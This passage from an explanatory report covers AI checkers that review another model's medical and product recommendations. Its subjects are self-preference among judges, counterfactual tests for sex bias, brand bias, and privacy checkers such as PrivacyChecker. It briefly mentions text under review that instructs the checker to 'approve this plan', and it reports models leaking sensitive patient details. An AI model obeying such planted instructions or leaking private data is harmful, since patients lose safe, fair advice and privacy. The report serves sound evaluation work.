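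Praise had little effect on scores, apart from the claim of careful revision. On questions about medical research, that claim added 1.08 points and a citation added 0.21. Unfavourable information had a larger effect, and all seven judges lowered their scores for it, from 0.36 points on average for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. A confident tone isn't always persuasive either, as Hussain and Nielbo found with wrong peers who sounded certain.

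Xu and colleagues also looked at the internal activity of three open models and found that misleading changes shifted it in a consistent direction. Adding that shift to the activity for an unchanged answer biased the score, and subtracting it for a changed answer returned the score almost to normal. A random shift of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. The researchers altered the activity to test what causes the bias and don't propose this as a remedy. The activity also helped predict which scores would drop, with an AUROC of 0.82 on new kinds of questions, compared with 0.63 for a language model that only read the text.

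Most clinics can't inspect their checker's internal workings, but they can delete claims about a plan's source, revision history or earlier reviews before the checker reads it. In Xu's tests, these claims were separate from the answer, so deleting them would have restored the original text exactly. The text under review can also contain instructions to the checker, such as "approve this plan."

### Choosing a checker from another family

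Using a different model from the generator's family as the checker doesn't avoid self-preference. In Ansari's study, judges ranked answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, although that average includes each judge's own answers. Pombal and colleagues excluded judges' own answers and still found that GPT-5 passed faulty code 11.9 times as often when it came from GPT-oss-120B, a model in the same family, as when it came from unrelated models.

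A checker from another model family avoids this favouritism but can be unfair in other ways. On HealthBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 overrated GPT-5 by 1.9 points, less than half as much as GPT-5 overrated itself, while Gemma 3 27B underrated GPT-5 by 7.5 points. A clinic that switched from GPT-5 to Gemma to check GPT-5's recommendations would miss fewer faults but get more false alarms.

A majority vote among judges from five families lowered GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench from 20.15 to 4.18, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, the vote made no significant difference. Voting can't remove the bias completely, partly because the judges tend to pass the same faulty answers.

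Companies often train one model on another model's text, so models with different names can still be related. Pombal and colleagues cite 2025 research by Dawei Li and others that found judges favour models trained on the judges' own output. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) found that image-captioning models in some families favour one another, and suggest that shared components and training data are the cause. Combining several judges reduced this bias.

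Pombal's team did not test a way to reduce a judge's favouritism towards models trained on its output. A clinic can ask the developers of the checker and the generator whether either model was trained on the other's output, but they may not know or may not say. The clinic can also give the checker faulty plans from several generators and see whether it passes more of those from the generator the clinic uses.

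## Can a model detect social and commercial bias in recommendations?

A generator can favor some patients or products over others, and how easily a checker can notice depends on where the bias appears. If the clinic's assistant writes that women tend to exaggerate knee pain, a checker can find the stereotype by reading that one plan. If the assistant instead omits a referral that it would give a similar man, the omission shows up only when someone compares the two plans. Detecting commercial bias also requires a comparison, because a plan that recommends a well-known brand of knee brace doesn't show whether the assistant chose it for its quality or its name.

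*DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) defines bias in text in a way that a checker can apply. An answer is directly biased if it makes or endorses a derogatory or stereotypical claim about a social group. It is implicitly biased if it justifies or reinforces such a claim without stating it. An answer that mentions a stereotype to reject it is not biased. The missing referral would not count as biased under this definition, because leaving something out doesn't endorse any claim.

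### Running a counterfactual test

The clinic starts by turning 400 past requests into pairs. It removes the identifying details and writes each request in two versions, one for a man and one for a woman, with nothing else changed. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *MEDEQUALQA*, changed only the patient's pronouns. If the clinic signals sex or race through names, it needs several names for each group, because a model may react to one particular name. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used two names per group for their own cases and ten for another set.

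Next, the clinic sends all 800 requests to the generator in separate sessions with the same settings. Some providers let the user fix the seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Using the same seed for both versions should reduce accidental differences. The clinic should also send some requests twice, unchanged. The share of these repeats that get different advice is the noise floor.

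The checker then judges whether the plans differ in substance. The safest method is to remove the patient's sex from each plan and then ask a narrow question about it, such as whether it refers the patient to a specialist. The checker then only has to read the plan and cannot apply a stereotype of its own.

Finally, the clinic counts the answers:

| | Woman referred | Woman not referred | Total |
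|---|---|---|---|
| Man referred | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Man not referred | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 220 | 180 | 400 |

The assistant refers 60% of the men and 55% of the women. In 340 pairs it treats both patients alike, so all the evidence about direction comes from the other 60. If sex made no difference, these would split about evenly, with 30 referrals for men only and 30 for women only. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split of 40 and 20 is from an even one:

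$$\chi^2 = \frac{(40-20)^2}{40+20} = 6.67.$$

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01). The 95% confidence interval for the five-point gap runs from about 1 to 9 points. With only 100 pairs in the same proportions, the statistic would be 1.67 and the p-value about 0.20, so the clinic would probably have dismissed the same gap as noise.

No single recommendation could have revealed this, because the assistant left the referral out of 160 men's plans as well as 180 women's. Even a pair in which only the man got a referral is weak evidence, because in 20 other pairs only the woman got one.

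The p-value also depends on how the clinic ran the test. If the clinic checked 20 different recommendations and reported the one with the largest gap, it would need a p-value below about 0.0025, and this result would miss that threshold. The clinic would also need 400 different cases, because asking about 40 cases ten times each gives far less information. Young and Matthews used only six cases in one part of their study, so the smallest p-value they could have obtained there was 2/64, or about 0.03, however often they repeated the questions.

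When advice is too varied for a yes-or-no question, the checker can compare two answers side by side. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with real requests to ChatGPT in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They generated answers to the same request for users with different names, and GPT-4o judged whether each pair of answers reinforced a harmful stereotype. Suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John counts as a stereotype, but the model might have made the opposite suggestions on another try. To cancel out this random variation, the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. The net rate for gender was below 0.1% on ordinary requests, but rose above 2% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories, where a model has the most freedom.

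### Does medical advice differ between patients?

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the largest study of this question, in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that changed the description of the patient but not the clinical facts. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

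Young and Matthews found almost no such differences in their study of pain treatment. They tested 17 models, some with several settings, on six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. Of 1,386 comparisons between a white man and another patient, none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The models also rated the patients' pain very similarly. On the clinician's cases, 237 of 238 differences in these ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

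The result is less reassuring for opioids, where the first part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The models also had to answer in a fixed format, which may hide bias that would appear in a longer plan. But the choice of model mattered more than the patient's race or sex. The models recommended the high opioid dose for the same white man in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings.

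These studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because Omar and colleagues tested more traits. The very large gap they found in mental health assessments was for LGBTQIA+ patients, whom the pain study didn't include. Young and Matthews also cite a triage study in which psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. A clinic that tests only for bias by race and sex could miss the traits that most affect its assistant's recommendations.

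The same two researchers did find a sex difference in emergency triage. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate the urgency of 9,346 cases from an American hospital, with each patient described both as a man and as a woman. They changed the first name along with the sex, and also ran a version that hid the patient's name, age and sex.

| Model | Rating changed with sex | Women rated less urgent, for each man rated less urgent | Rating changed with identity hidden |
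|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews treat any rate above 5% in the first column as a sign that the model is sensitive to gender. The last column makes this doubtful. With name, age and sex hidden, the two versions of a case should be practically identical, so any change in the rating is probably random. In that condition, DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron changed their ratings about as often as in the first column, or more often. Nemotron looks more erratic than biased, which is also a good reason not to use it for triage. The researchers measured this random variation directly only for Gemini, whose rating changed in 2 of 499 repeats.

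Random changes should go in both directions equally often, so the ratio in the middle column is better evidence of bias. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about 8% of pairs and the man in about 4%. For chest pain, it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) also separates ratings that are too low, which can delay treatment, from those that are too high, which use up staff and beds.

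Hiding the patient's identity lowered DeepSeek's ratio to 1.00, but it also lowered the model's agreement with human triage, from a weighted κ of 0.535 to 0.446. When Young and Matthews hid the name and sex but kept the age, the ratio was 1.25. Telling a model to be fair had unpredictable effects. It lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 without loss of accuracy, but GPT-4.1-Nano then changed its ratings in 38.1% of pairs, up from 9.9%. A clinic that tries either remedy should repeat the counterfactual test afterwards.

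### Measuring fairness in lists of films and songs

When the recommendation is a list, two versions will almost always differ somewhere, so researchers measure how much. In *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems*, Sah, Lian and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash for 25 songs or films that a fan of a certain artist or director might like. Then they asked again with a trait added, such as the fan's religion or gender. One of their similarity measures is the Jaccard index, the number of titles on both lists divided by the number of distinct titles across the two. Two lists of 25 songs that share 15 have an index of 15/35, or about 0.43.

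Let $\text{Sim}(a)$ be the average similarity between the list without a trait and the list for trait value $a$, and let $A$ be the set of values, such as the four religions in the study. Two scores describe how unequal the similarities are:

$$\text{SNSR} = \max_{a \in A} \text{Sim}(a) - \min_{a \in A} \text{Sim}(a),$$

$$\text{SNSV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\bigl(\text{Sim}(a) - \overline{\text{Sim}}\bigr)^2}.$$

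SNSR is the gap between the most and least similar groups, and SNSV is the standard deviation across all groups. For songs, SNSR was 0.348 for religion, 0.136 for continent and 0.039 for gender. The order was the same for films, at 0.260, 0.151 and 0.035.

These scores show which groups get lists furthest from the default, but they can miss differences between groups. If the men's and women's lists each share 15 songs with the default list, SNSR is zero, even if the two lists have only five songs in common. Traits with more values also tend to have a larger gap by chance. Some of the reported numbers don't fit the formulas. With only two genders, SNSV has to be half of SNSR, or 0.019 for songs, but the published figure is 0.012. The gap for religion is large enough to take seriously, though it comes from one older model.

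### Brands, popularity and persuasive labels

A counterfactual test also works for products if you change the brand instead of the patient's sex. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, gave four models a shopping question and five product pages to rank. On one page they replaced the real names with invented ones and kept the facts the same. The page ranked lower under the invented brand. Rewriting the page to appeal to AI search engines, a common marketing technique, did little to improve its ranking.

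In a separate part of the study, three AI search engines answered 80 questions from the Italian market about insurance, travel, fashion and sport. The engines cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. The models favoured popular brands even with web search off, so the preference comes at least partly from training. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found a similar preference for American brands and places, whatever kind of user was asking.

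Bias toward known brands may do buyers little harm. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), known brands got the recommendation almost every time when the products were otherwise identical, but this advantage disappeared once there was any difference in quality. A patient who gets the famous knee brace instead of an equally good one has lost little, unless it costs more, but the company that makes the other brace might lose nearly all its recommendations.

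Persuasive labels can do more damage because they can make a model choose a worse option. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built lists of papers, products and job candidates in which one option was slightly better than the rest. In the shopping and hiring lists, each weaker option failed one of the criteria that the best option met. The researchers then added a cue to one of the weaker options and counted how often the model still picked the best one.

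| Cue added to a weaker option | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper from a famous institution | 95% → 57% | 92.5% → 60% | 94% → 84% | 85% → 68% |
| Product with high sales | 84% → 55.5% | 86.5% → 62.5% | 86% → 66.5% | 89.5% → 71% |
| Product in a flash sale | 72% → 72.5% | 86.5% → 84% | 86% → 68% | 89.5% → 90% |
| Candidate recommended by a chief executive | 83.5% → 41.5% | 64.5% → 44% | 82% → 73.5% | 80% → 74.5% |

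Small changes in this table mean little, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on shopping lists without any cue ranged from 72% to 94% across the experiments. But a fall of 38 or 42 points is far too large for this variation to explain.

The effect almost disappeared when the best option was clearly better. With a gap of one criterion, the chief executive's recommendation cut GPT-4o's accuracy on candidates from 85% to 73.5%. With a gap of two, accuracy stayed at about 99%. A clinic that tests its assistant only with easy choices could wrongly conclude that labels don't affect it. When GPT-4o was warned about such cues, high sales figures reduced its accuracy by 8.5 points instead of 19.5.

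The clinic can have its checker compare products under neutral names like "Brace A" and "Brace B", with sales claims removed. The descriptions should keep facts linked to a brand, such as a safety recall. A model can also look for text that someone has altered to promote a product. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on product titles that another model had manipulated. A detector like this examines the product's description, so it would not detect the assistant's preference for a famous name.

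### How well do checkers agree with people about bias?

Few studies have compared checkers' judgments of social bias with people's, and most used small samples. None of the studies below asked a checker to compare treatment plans for similar patients, which is what the clinic needs.

Checkers do fairly well on the narrower task of labelling text. Hida and colleagues measured agreement using AC1, a score on which 1 is perfect. GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 against the majority view of three people, who scored 0.76 with one another. But the comparison used only 125 answers, and the three people co-wrote the paper. *FairI Tales* (2025), a study of stereotypes in India, reports over 90% agreement on samples of 250 answers. In *AccessEval* (2025), which concerns disability, three judge models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.78 to 0.86.

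Judge models agree less with humans when the question is more subtle. In *BiasTrace* (2026), a judge model labelled the reasoning that leads to biased answers. Its κ with human labels was 0.64 to 0.84 for features such as assumptions about a group, but only 0.30 to 0.46 for two others, including whether the model acknowledged a bias. The researchers dropped two more labels because agreement on them was even lower. Two judges in *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) matched the human majority in 82% to 86% of stories when asked about status, but in only about 69% when asked who the main character was.

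People sometimes disagree with each other too. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) compares how technical and how helpful a model's answers are for different users. The judge's scores correlated with people's average scores at 0.557 for technicality and 0.423 for helpfulness, which was still higher than the agreement between individual people. A small difference in helpfulness between men and women would be hard to detect with ratings this noisy.

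The accuracy of a checker can also depend on the group. Eloundou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with the average ratings of crowd workers on about 50 pairs of answers for each comparison, then repeated this with models from other companies. The table shows the correlations:

| Judge | Gender | Asian names | Black names | Hispanic names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
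| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.39 | −0.09 |

The researchers conclude that judges from other families did not agree with people substantially more. This is true for three of the columns, but Llama did twice as well as GPT-4o on Hispanic names. With so few pairs, part of that difference could be chance. These models are two years old, and newer ones may do better. Still, a clinic that has validated its checker for gender can't assume it works for ethnicity.

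Results were also uneven on a much larger benchmark. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined twelve datasets into 46,781 texts with labels for the groups they target. Small models trained for the task did well overall, but accuracy varied between groups and was lower for texts that target people in more than one group, such as Black women. Safety filters, which companies use to block harmful content, missed the subtler biases. A clinic that relies on such a filter would probably catch insults but miss a plan that attributes a woman's knee pain to stress.

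### Does the checker share the generator's biases?

*Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) warns that a judge may inherit or amplify biases from its own training data. The checker could then have the same biases as the generator, just as it can make the same factual errors.

There is little direct evidence on whether a model can detect these biases in recommendations. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (Liu and Chu, 2025) had 12 models from four families judge biased scenarios. Models from the same family tended to give more consistent judgments, which suggests choosing a checker from another family. Larger models did not reliably agree better with human values, so a larger checker may not help.

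Studies of recommendations that tested several models on the same cases give some indirect evidence that a second model's usefulness depends on the bias. All four models in Tang's experiment lost at least 18 points when a weaker product had high sales, so a checker from another company would probably share the generator's bias. The flash sale misled only GPT-4o, so a different checker could have caught that mistake. In triage, DeepSeek clearly rated women as less urgent, while Mistral and Nemotron did not.

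The clinic can test the checker for bias in much the same way as the generator. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes one method: researchers label an answer with, say, its author's gender or race and see whether the judge's verdict changes. A biased checker matters less in the counterfactual test. If it only reports whether each plan contains a referral and isn't given the patient's sex, its mistakes should affect men and women about equally.

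### Which differences are unjustified?

Sometimes a patient's traits should change the advice. Doctors generally advise against ibuprofen late in pregnancy, and women are more likely than men to tear a knee ligament in some sports, so a doctor might reasonably refer a woman sooner. For this reason, the triage study left out obstetric cases and other conditions that affect only one sex. A checker that flagged every difference between the advice given to men and women would produce false alarms and could lead the generator to give worse advice.

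Outside medicine, people disagree more about what counts as unfair. The fairness scores for songs count any difference between religions as a fault, but a user who mentions being Hindu may want the list to reflect it. Eloundou and colleagues found that a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. They describe an argument for adapting answers to what most users in a group would like, and the counterargument that a name doesn't reliably reveal who someone is. I find the counterargument stronger when the user has given only a name, but I favor adapting the answer when the user has brought up the trait.

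Brands raise the same problem. Monaco and colleagues note that established brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers, so favouring them may be what most buyers want. Tang's cues face a similar objection because high sales or a chief executive's recommendation can be evidence of quality. The invented brand names are a cleaner test because the facts on the page stay the same, but a buyer might still reasonably trust a company with a track record.

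Even when everyone agrees that a trait should not matter, the verdict depends on the definition of fairness. *Demographic parity* requires equal rates for both groups, so the clinic's assistant fails because it refers 60% of men and 55% of women. But the clinic might decide that only a gap of ten points or more matters. Young and Matthews used that margin for opioids and counted two rates as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within it. The clinic's interval runs from about 2 to 8 points, so the rates in the same 400 pairs differ significantly but also count as equivalent.

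*Counterfactual fairness* requires the same decision for the same person whatever their group, so the measure includes all 60 pairs with different outcomes, or 15%. If 30 of those pairs had favored each group, the assistant would have met demographic parity but failed this test, unless the differences were within the noise floor.

*Equalized odds* requires the assistant to be right equally often for both groups, among patients who need the referral and among those who don't. Whether it meets this standard depends on the doctors' judgment of each case. If they decide that a referral was right in exactly the 240 pairs where the man got one, the assistant failed to refer 40 women who needed it and referred 20 who didn't. If they decide that a referral was right in exactly the 220 pairs where the woman got one, the women's plans were all correct, but the assistant failed to refer 20 men who needed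 it and referred 40 who didn't. The counts in the table are the same in both cases, but women got the worse advice in the first and men in the second.

*Calibration* requires a rating to mean the same thing for each group. DeepSeek met this standard in the triage study. Among patients it gave the same urgency rating, hospital admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Yet its rating changes were the most one-sided of the five models', and it rated the woman less urgent more than twice as often as the man. DeepSeek could be both calibrated and biased because the bias changed the ratings of only a few percent of patients, too few to affect the admission rates much. As Young and Matthews note, Chouldechova proved that when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, parity, equalized odds and calibration can't all hold, except in special cases.

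A checker can count referrals under any of these definitions, but it can't choose between them. The clinic's doctors should decide before the test which recommendations may vary with which traits, and how large a gap they would act on. If they decide after seeing the results, they can find a definition under which almost any assistant looks fair.

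## Can a model catch a privacy leak before it is sent?

A fact-check would miss the leak in the clinic's note to the gym trainer. A counterfactual test that changed the patient's gender would also miss it, because the assistant might well have included a man's psychiatric history too. A checker needs a workable definition of privacy to catch the leak.

### The five parts of an information flow

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offered one in 2004 with her theory of contextual integrity, under which a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which the person first shared the information. Each flow has five parts:

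| Part | In the clinic's note |
|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic, through its assistant |
| Recipient | The gym trainer |
| Subject | The woman |
| Type of information | Exercises to avoid, psychiatric history |
| Conditions of transfer | She agreed that the clinic could tell the trainer how to protect her knee |

The list of exercises meets the conditions, but the psychiatric history doesn't. Changing one part can change the verdict, as the letter to her doctor showed. If the woman tells the trainer about her psychiatric history herself, the sender has changed and nobody has broken a norm. If she asks the clinic to explain her panic attacks to the trainer so that the trainer can help during one, the conditions have changed.

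Her kidney disease is a harder case. A trainer who only supervises exercise probably doesn't need the diagnosis. But some trainers also recommend protein supplements, which can be a bad idea for people with kidney disease.

A simpler filter searches the text for patterns such as names, phone numbers and card numbers. It would flag the woman's name, which the trainer needs, but let through the sentence "She has coped much better since her stay on the ward last spring" because it contains no name or number.

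Models also already tend to protect this kind of data best. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AgentCIScope, a set of 936 office tasks, and used it to test 12 AI agents, which are models that can act in applications such as email and calendars. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of the protected credit-card details and 29.4% of the social security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. A clinic should expect lower rates, because the benchmark kept only tasks that had already made a test agent leak. Some of the leaks are also debatable. For example, a human reviewer thought it was fine to tell hotel staff some of a guest's preferences, since that could improve the service.

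### Leaking what it knows to be private

A separate check may be useful even if the assistant already knows that psychiatric history is sensitive. In *Privacy in Action*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that models often don't apply this knowledge when they write. They used the 493 cases of PrivacyLens, an older benchmark in which an assistant with access to someone's files has to do something like answer an email. GPT-4o classed the sensitive information as sensitive 98.0% of the time when asked directly, but it leaked sensitive information in 33.1% of cases when it wrote the message, even though its prompt told it to respect privacy.

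The researchers read the reasoning GPT-4o wrote before the leaks and found that it rarely mentioned privacy and was almost entirely about finishing the task. In one example, GPT-4o wrote that all the information was relevant and then went straight to the draft. A privacy check makes the model assess whether the information should be shared, a step it otherwise tends to skip.

A checker would probably do worse than the 98.0%, because a direct question points the model to the item in doubt, while a checker has to find that item in a finished note.

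### How PrivacyChecker works

Wang's team built a tool called PrivacyChecker to close this gap. In its basic form, it adds three steps to the generator's own prompt:

1. The model lists every flow of information that the task might involve and fills in the five parts for each. A flow may cover only one kind of information, so the model has to separate details that concern different people, times, places or purposes.
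2. For each flow, the model considers whether the task really requires the detail. If it does, the model decides whether sharing it with this recipient is acceptable, and writes A for yes or B for no.
3. The model writes the message. It may not quote or paraphrase anything marked B, but it can put a general summary in its place.

For the note to the trainer, the model should mark the exercises A and the psychiatric history B. The summary in the last step needs care, because the trainer would still learn from a phrase like "other health issues" that there are some.

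The prompt includes a worked example that is stricter than contextual integrity requires. A user asks for a reply to a colleague about the quarterly report and the user's medical appointment. The example marks the sales figures and meeting times A but the appointment details B, although the user's request to mention the appointment would normally count in favour of sharing them. A clinic that copied this example might withhold information its patients had asked it to pass on.

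PrivacyChecker reduced leaks in all eight model versions the researchers tested, six of which are shown in the table. The first column gives results for the models with only a general instruction to respect privacy.

| Model | Leaks without PrivacyChecker | Leaks with PrivacyChecker | Helpfulness (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1% | 7.3% | 2.58 → 2.35 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% | 2.69 → 2.45 |
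| GPT-4.5 | 29.4% | 9.6% | 2.64 → 2.57 |
| o1 | 27.2% | 11.6% | 2.69 → 2.63 |
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 36.1% | 11.8% | 2.62 → 2.40 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 39.8% | 24.2% | 2.68 → 2.65 |

The paper reports that leaks fell by more than 75% across models, but only DeepSeek-R1 clearly reached that figure. Leaks fell by 57% for o1 and 39% for the smallest Qwen model. All the models also became slightly less helpful, but this doesn't fully explain the drop in leaks. Among GPT-4o's most helpful messages, the leak rate still fell from 33.6% to 9.2%.

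DeepSeek-R1 still leaked in 36 cases, and the researchers read all of them. In 18, the model had listed the sensitive flow but judged it acceptable. In 11, it had correctly judged the flow unacceptable but leaked the information anyway. It had overlooked the flow in only three cases, and the other four came from unreliable scoring. A clinic that lets the generator check itself therefore can't assume that the finished note will be consistent with the model's judgment, so a person or a program has to read the note itself.

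Writing the verdicts down reduces leaks, especially for weaker models. When the model judged without stating its verdicts, GPT-4o's leak rate rose from 8.3% to 11.4%, and that of Qwen3-14B without reasoning rose from 15.9% to 30.6%.

In another test, the researchers gave the model the sensitive flow instead of asking it to find one, and GPT-4o's leaks fell to 4.3%. They conclude that finding flows more accurately would help. But the prompt also told the model that the flow was sensitive and not to share it, so the model no longer had to judge that for itself. DeepSeek's failures suggest that bad judgments cause more leaks than overlooked flows do.

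PrivacyChecker can also run as a separate tool that reads the draft. In a test of 150 cases with working Gmail and Notion accounts, the researchers told OpenAI's o3 to submit each email to the tool and revise it until the tool found no leak. Leaks fell from 26.3% without PrivacyChecker to 5.3% with the separate tool and 8.0% when the steps were part of o3's own instructions. In a second version of the test, where another agent made the request, the separate tool did slightly worse, at 8.7% compared with 6.7%. The differences between the two setups amount to three or four cases out of 150, so the study doesn't show that a separate check is better than a built-in one.

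Harder tasks weakened the protection. On 36 new cases that involved three applications instead of two, PrivacyChecker cut leaks only from 28.6% to 16.7%.

### Separate roles for finding, checking and writing

*1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides the task of summarizing a meeting among three roles. An extractor lists what happened, a checker labels each item private or public, and a writer produces the summary. In the test transcripts, three people discuss a secret about a colleague along with ordinary business, and the colleague joins later. A good summary covers the ordinary business and leaves out the secret.

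The table shows how often GPT-4o leaked the secret, how often it left out public information, and how often it did at least one of the two.

| Arrangement | Leaked the secret | Omitted public facts | Either fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One role, simple prompt | 23.0% | 12.0% | 26.3% |
| One role, told to list, label and then write | 2.0% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| Three roles, checker marks private items | 5.0% | 20.0% | 24.5% |
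| Three roles, checker passes on only public items | 15.0% | 9.0% | 23.5% |
| Three roles, checker marks private items, writer can't see the transcript | 8.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |

Compared with the simple prompt, using three roles with items marked public or private cut leaks from 23.0% to 5.0% but raised omissions from 12.0% to 20.0%. When the checker instead passed the writer only the public items, omissions fell but leaks tripled to 15.0%. The writer could still read the transcript in that arrangement, but leaks stayed at 15.0% when it couldn't, so the checker had probably labelled some of the secrets as public.

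One role that followed the same steps in a single prompt leaked less than any of the three-role arrangements, at 2.0%, but it left out public facts in nearly a third of summaries. A better prompt could therefore provide most of the secrecy gained by separating the roles, but separating them preserved more of the useful content. For the trainer's note, that difference could determine whether the warning about deep squats stays in after the privacy check.

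GPT-4o was used for all three roles, so these results test the effect of separating the tasks, not of using a different model. The best arrangement also depended on the model. Llama-3.1-70B leaked the secret in 3.0% of summaries when only public items were passed on and in 24.0% when private items were marked, the reverse of GPT-4o's pattern. GPT-4o's best result was 17.5% of summaries with either fault, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the simple prompt.

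Li's team also tried the three roles on PrivacyLens. With them, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 kept sensitive information private 15 to 19 percentage points more often, with almost no loss of helpfulness. With o3, the three roles protected the information in more than 92% of cases but scored below 1.6 out of 3 for helpfulness. A checker can get a high privacy score by removing nearly everything, so a clinic should also measure omissions.

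### Do current models do better?

Most of these models are now old. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones. Its benchmark, released in July 2026 and later revised, has 265 scenarios in which several colleagues share an AI system that must make a decision, such as whether a patient can leave hospital. Fixed rules determine the right decision and which facts it depends on. For example, a stable patient who needs help walking can go home with support if someone there can help, so the system needs those facts and should leave out the rest.

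The researchers compared three designs. In the first, a single assistant has everyone's information. In the other two, each person has an assistant that holds only what that person knows, and the assistants communicate either through a coordinator or directly. All the models had a strict instruction to put privacy first. Each cell shows the share of inappropriate facts that the system disclosed, followed by the share of needed facts that it gathered.

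| Model | Single assistant | Through a coordinator | Directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% / 96.7% | 57.9% / 86.8% | 47.5% / 60.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% / 97.9% | 35.3% / 80.2% | 19.7% / 55.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.0% / 94.2% | 32.7% / 62.0% | 24.8% / 44.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 43.0% / 94.6% | 22.6% / 55.8% | 17.3% / 49.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1% / 98.0% | 12.5% / 55.3% | 10.4% / 53.9% |
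| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% / 98.7% | 18.1% / 82.9% | 11.4% / 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% / 97.0% | 16.1% / 58.9% | 9.2% / 53.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% / 90.6% | 15.6% / 78.4% | 11.9% / 69.4% |

Dividing the information among separate assistants reduced inappropriate disclosures for nearly every model. The average fell from 36.8% with one assistant to 19.0% when separate assistants communicated directly. But the assistants also shared fewer of the facts needed for the decision. GPT-5.6 Sol gathered 97.0% of those facts with one assistant and only 53.9% with several.

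The disclosure rates are higher than what an outsider would see. PiSAs counts a fact as disclosed if it appears in the notes the system collects for its decision or in messages between the assistants, even if the final answer leaves it out. A fact also counts if it appears in any one of three runs.

### What a filter adds

Gupta and colleagues then added PrivacyChecker to filter what the single assistant passes on. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol's inappropriate disclosures fell from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of needed facts it gathered also fell, from 97.0% to 77.9%.

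The filter may account for little of the improvement, however. The 24.8% comes from the full benchmark, while the filtered result comes from a smaller sample of the same nine kinds of task. In a separate experiment on 36 scenarios covering those nine kinds, the researchers also ran Sol without a filter. The table compares those results with the filtered ones, again with disclosures first and needed facts second.

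| Privacy instruction | Sol without a filter | Sol with PrivacyChecker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% / 92.2% | 16.1% / 92.8% |
| Mild | 17.7% / 94.5% | 15.6% / 91.3% |
| Strict | 6.5% / 81.4% | 6.2% / 77.9% |

If the samples are comparable, the strict instruction accounts for most of the improvement and the filter for very little. This comparison is rough because the two samples may contain different scenarios, but it is probably fairer than the reported one. A clinic that adds a privacy filter should test the same notes with and without it.

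The researchers also tried cross-verification with Privasis-Cleaner, a small model separate from Sol that is trained to rewrite text to remove private details. With the strict instruction and only a one-sentence description of the task, the cleaner left disclosures at 5.9% and needed facts at 74.6%, which is little better for privacy than Sol alone and worse for content. When the researchers told the cleaner exactly what to remove and what to rephrase, instead of leaving it to decide, disclosures fell to 2.1%, with about the same share of needed facts.

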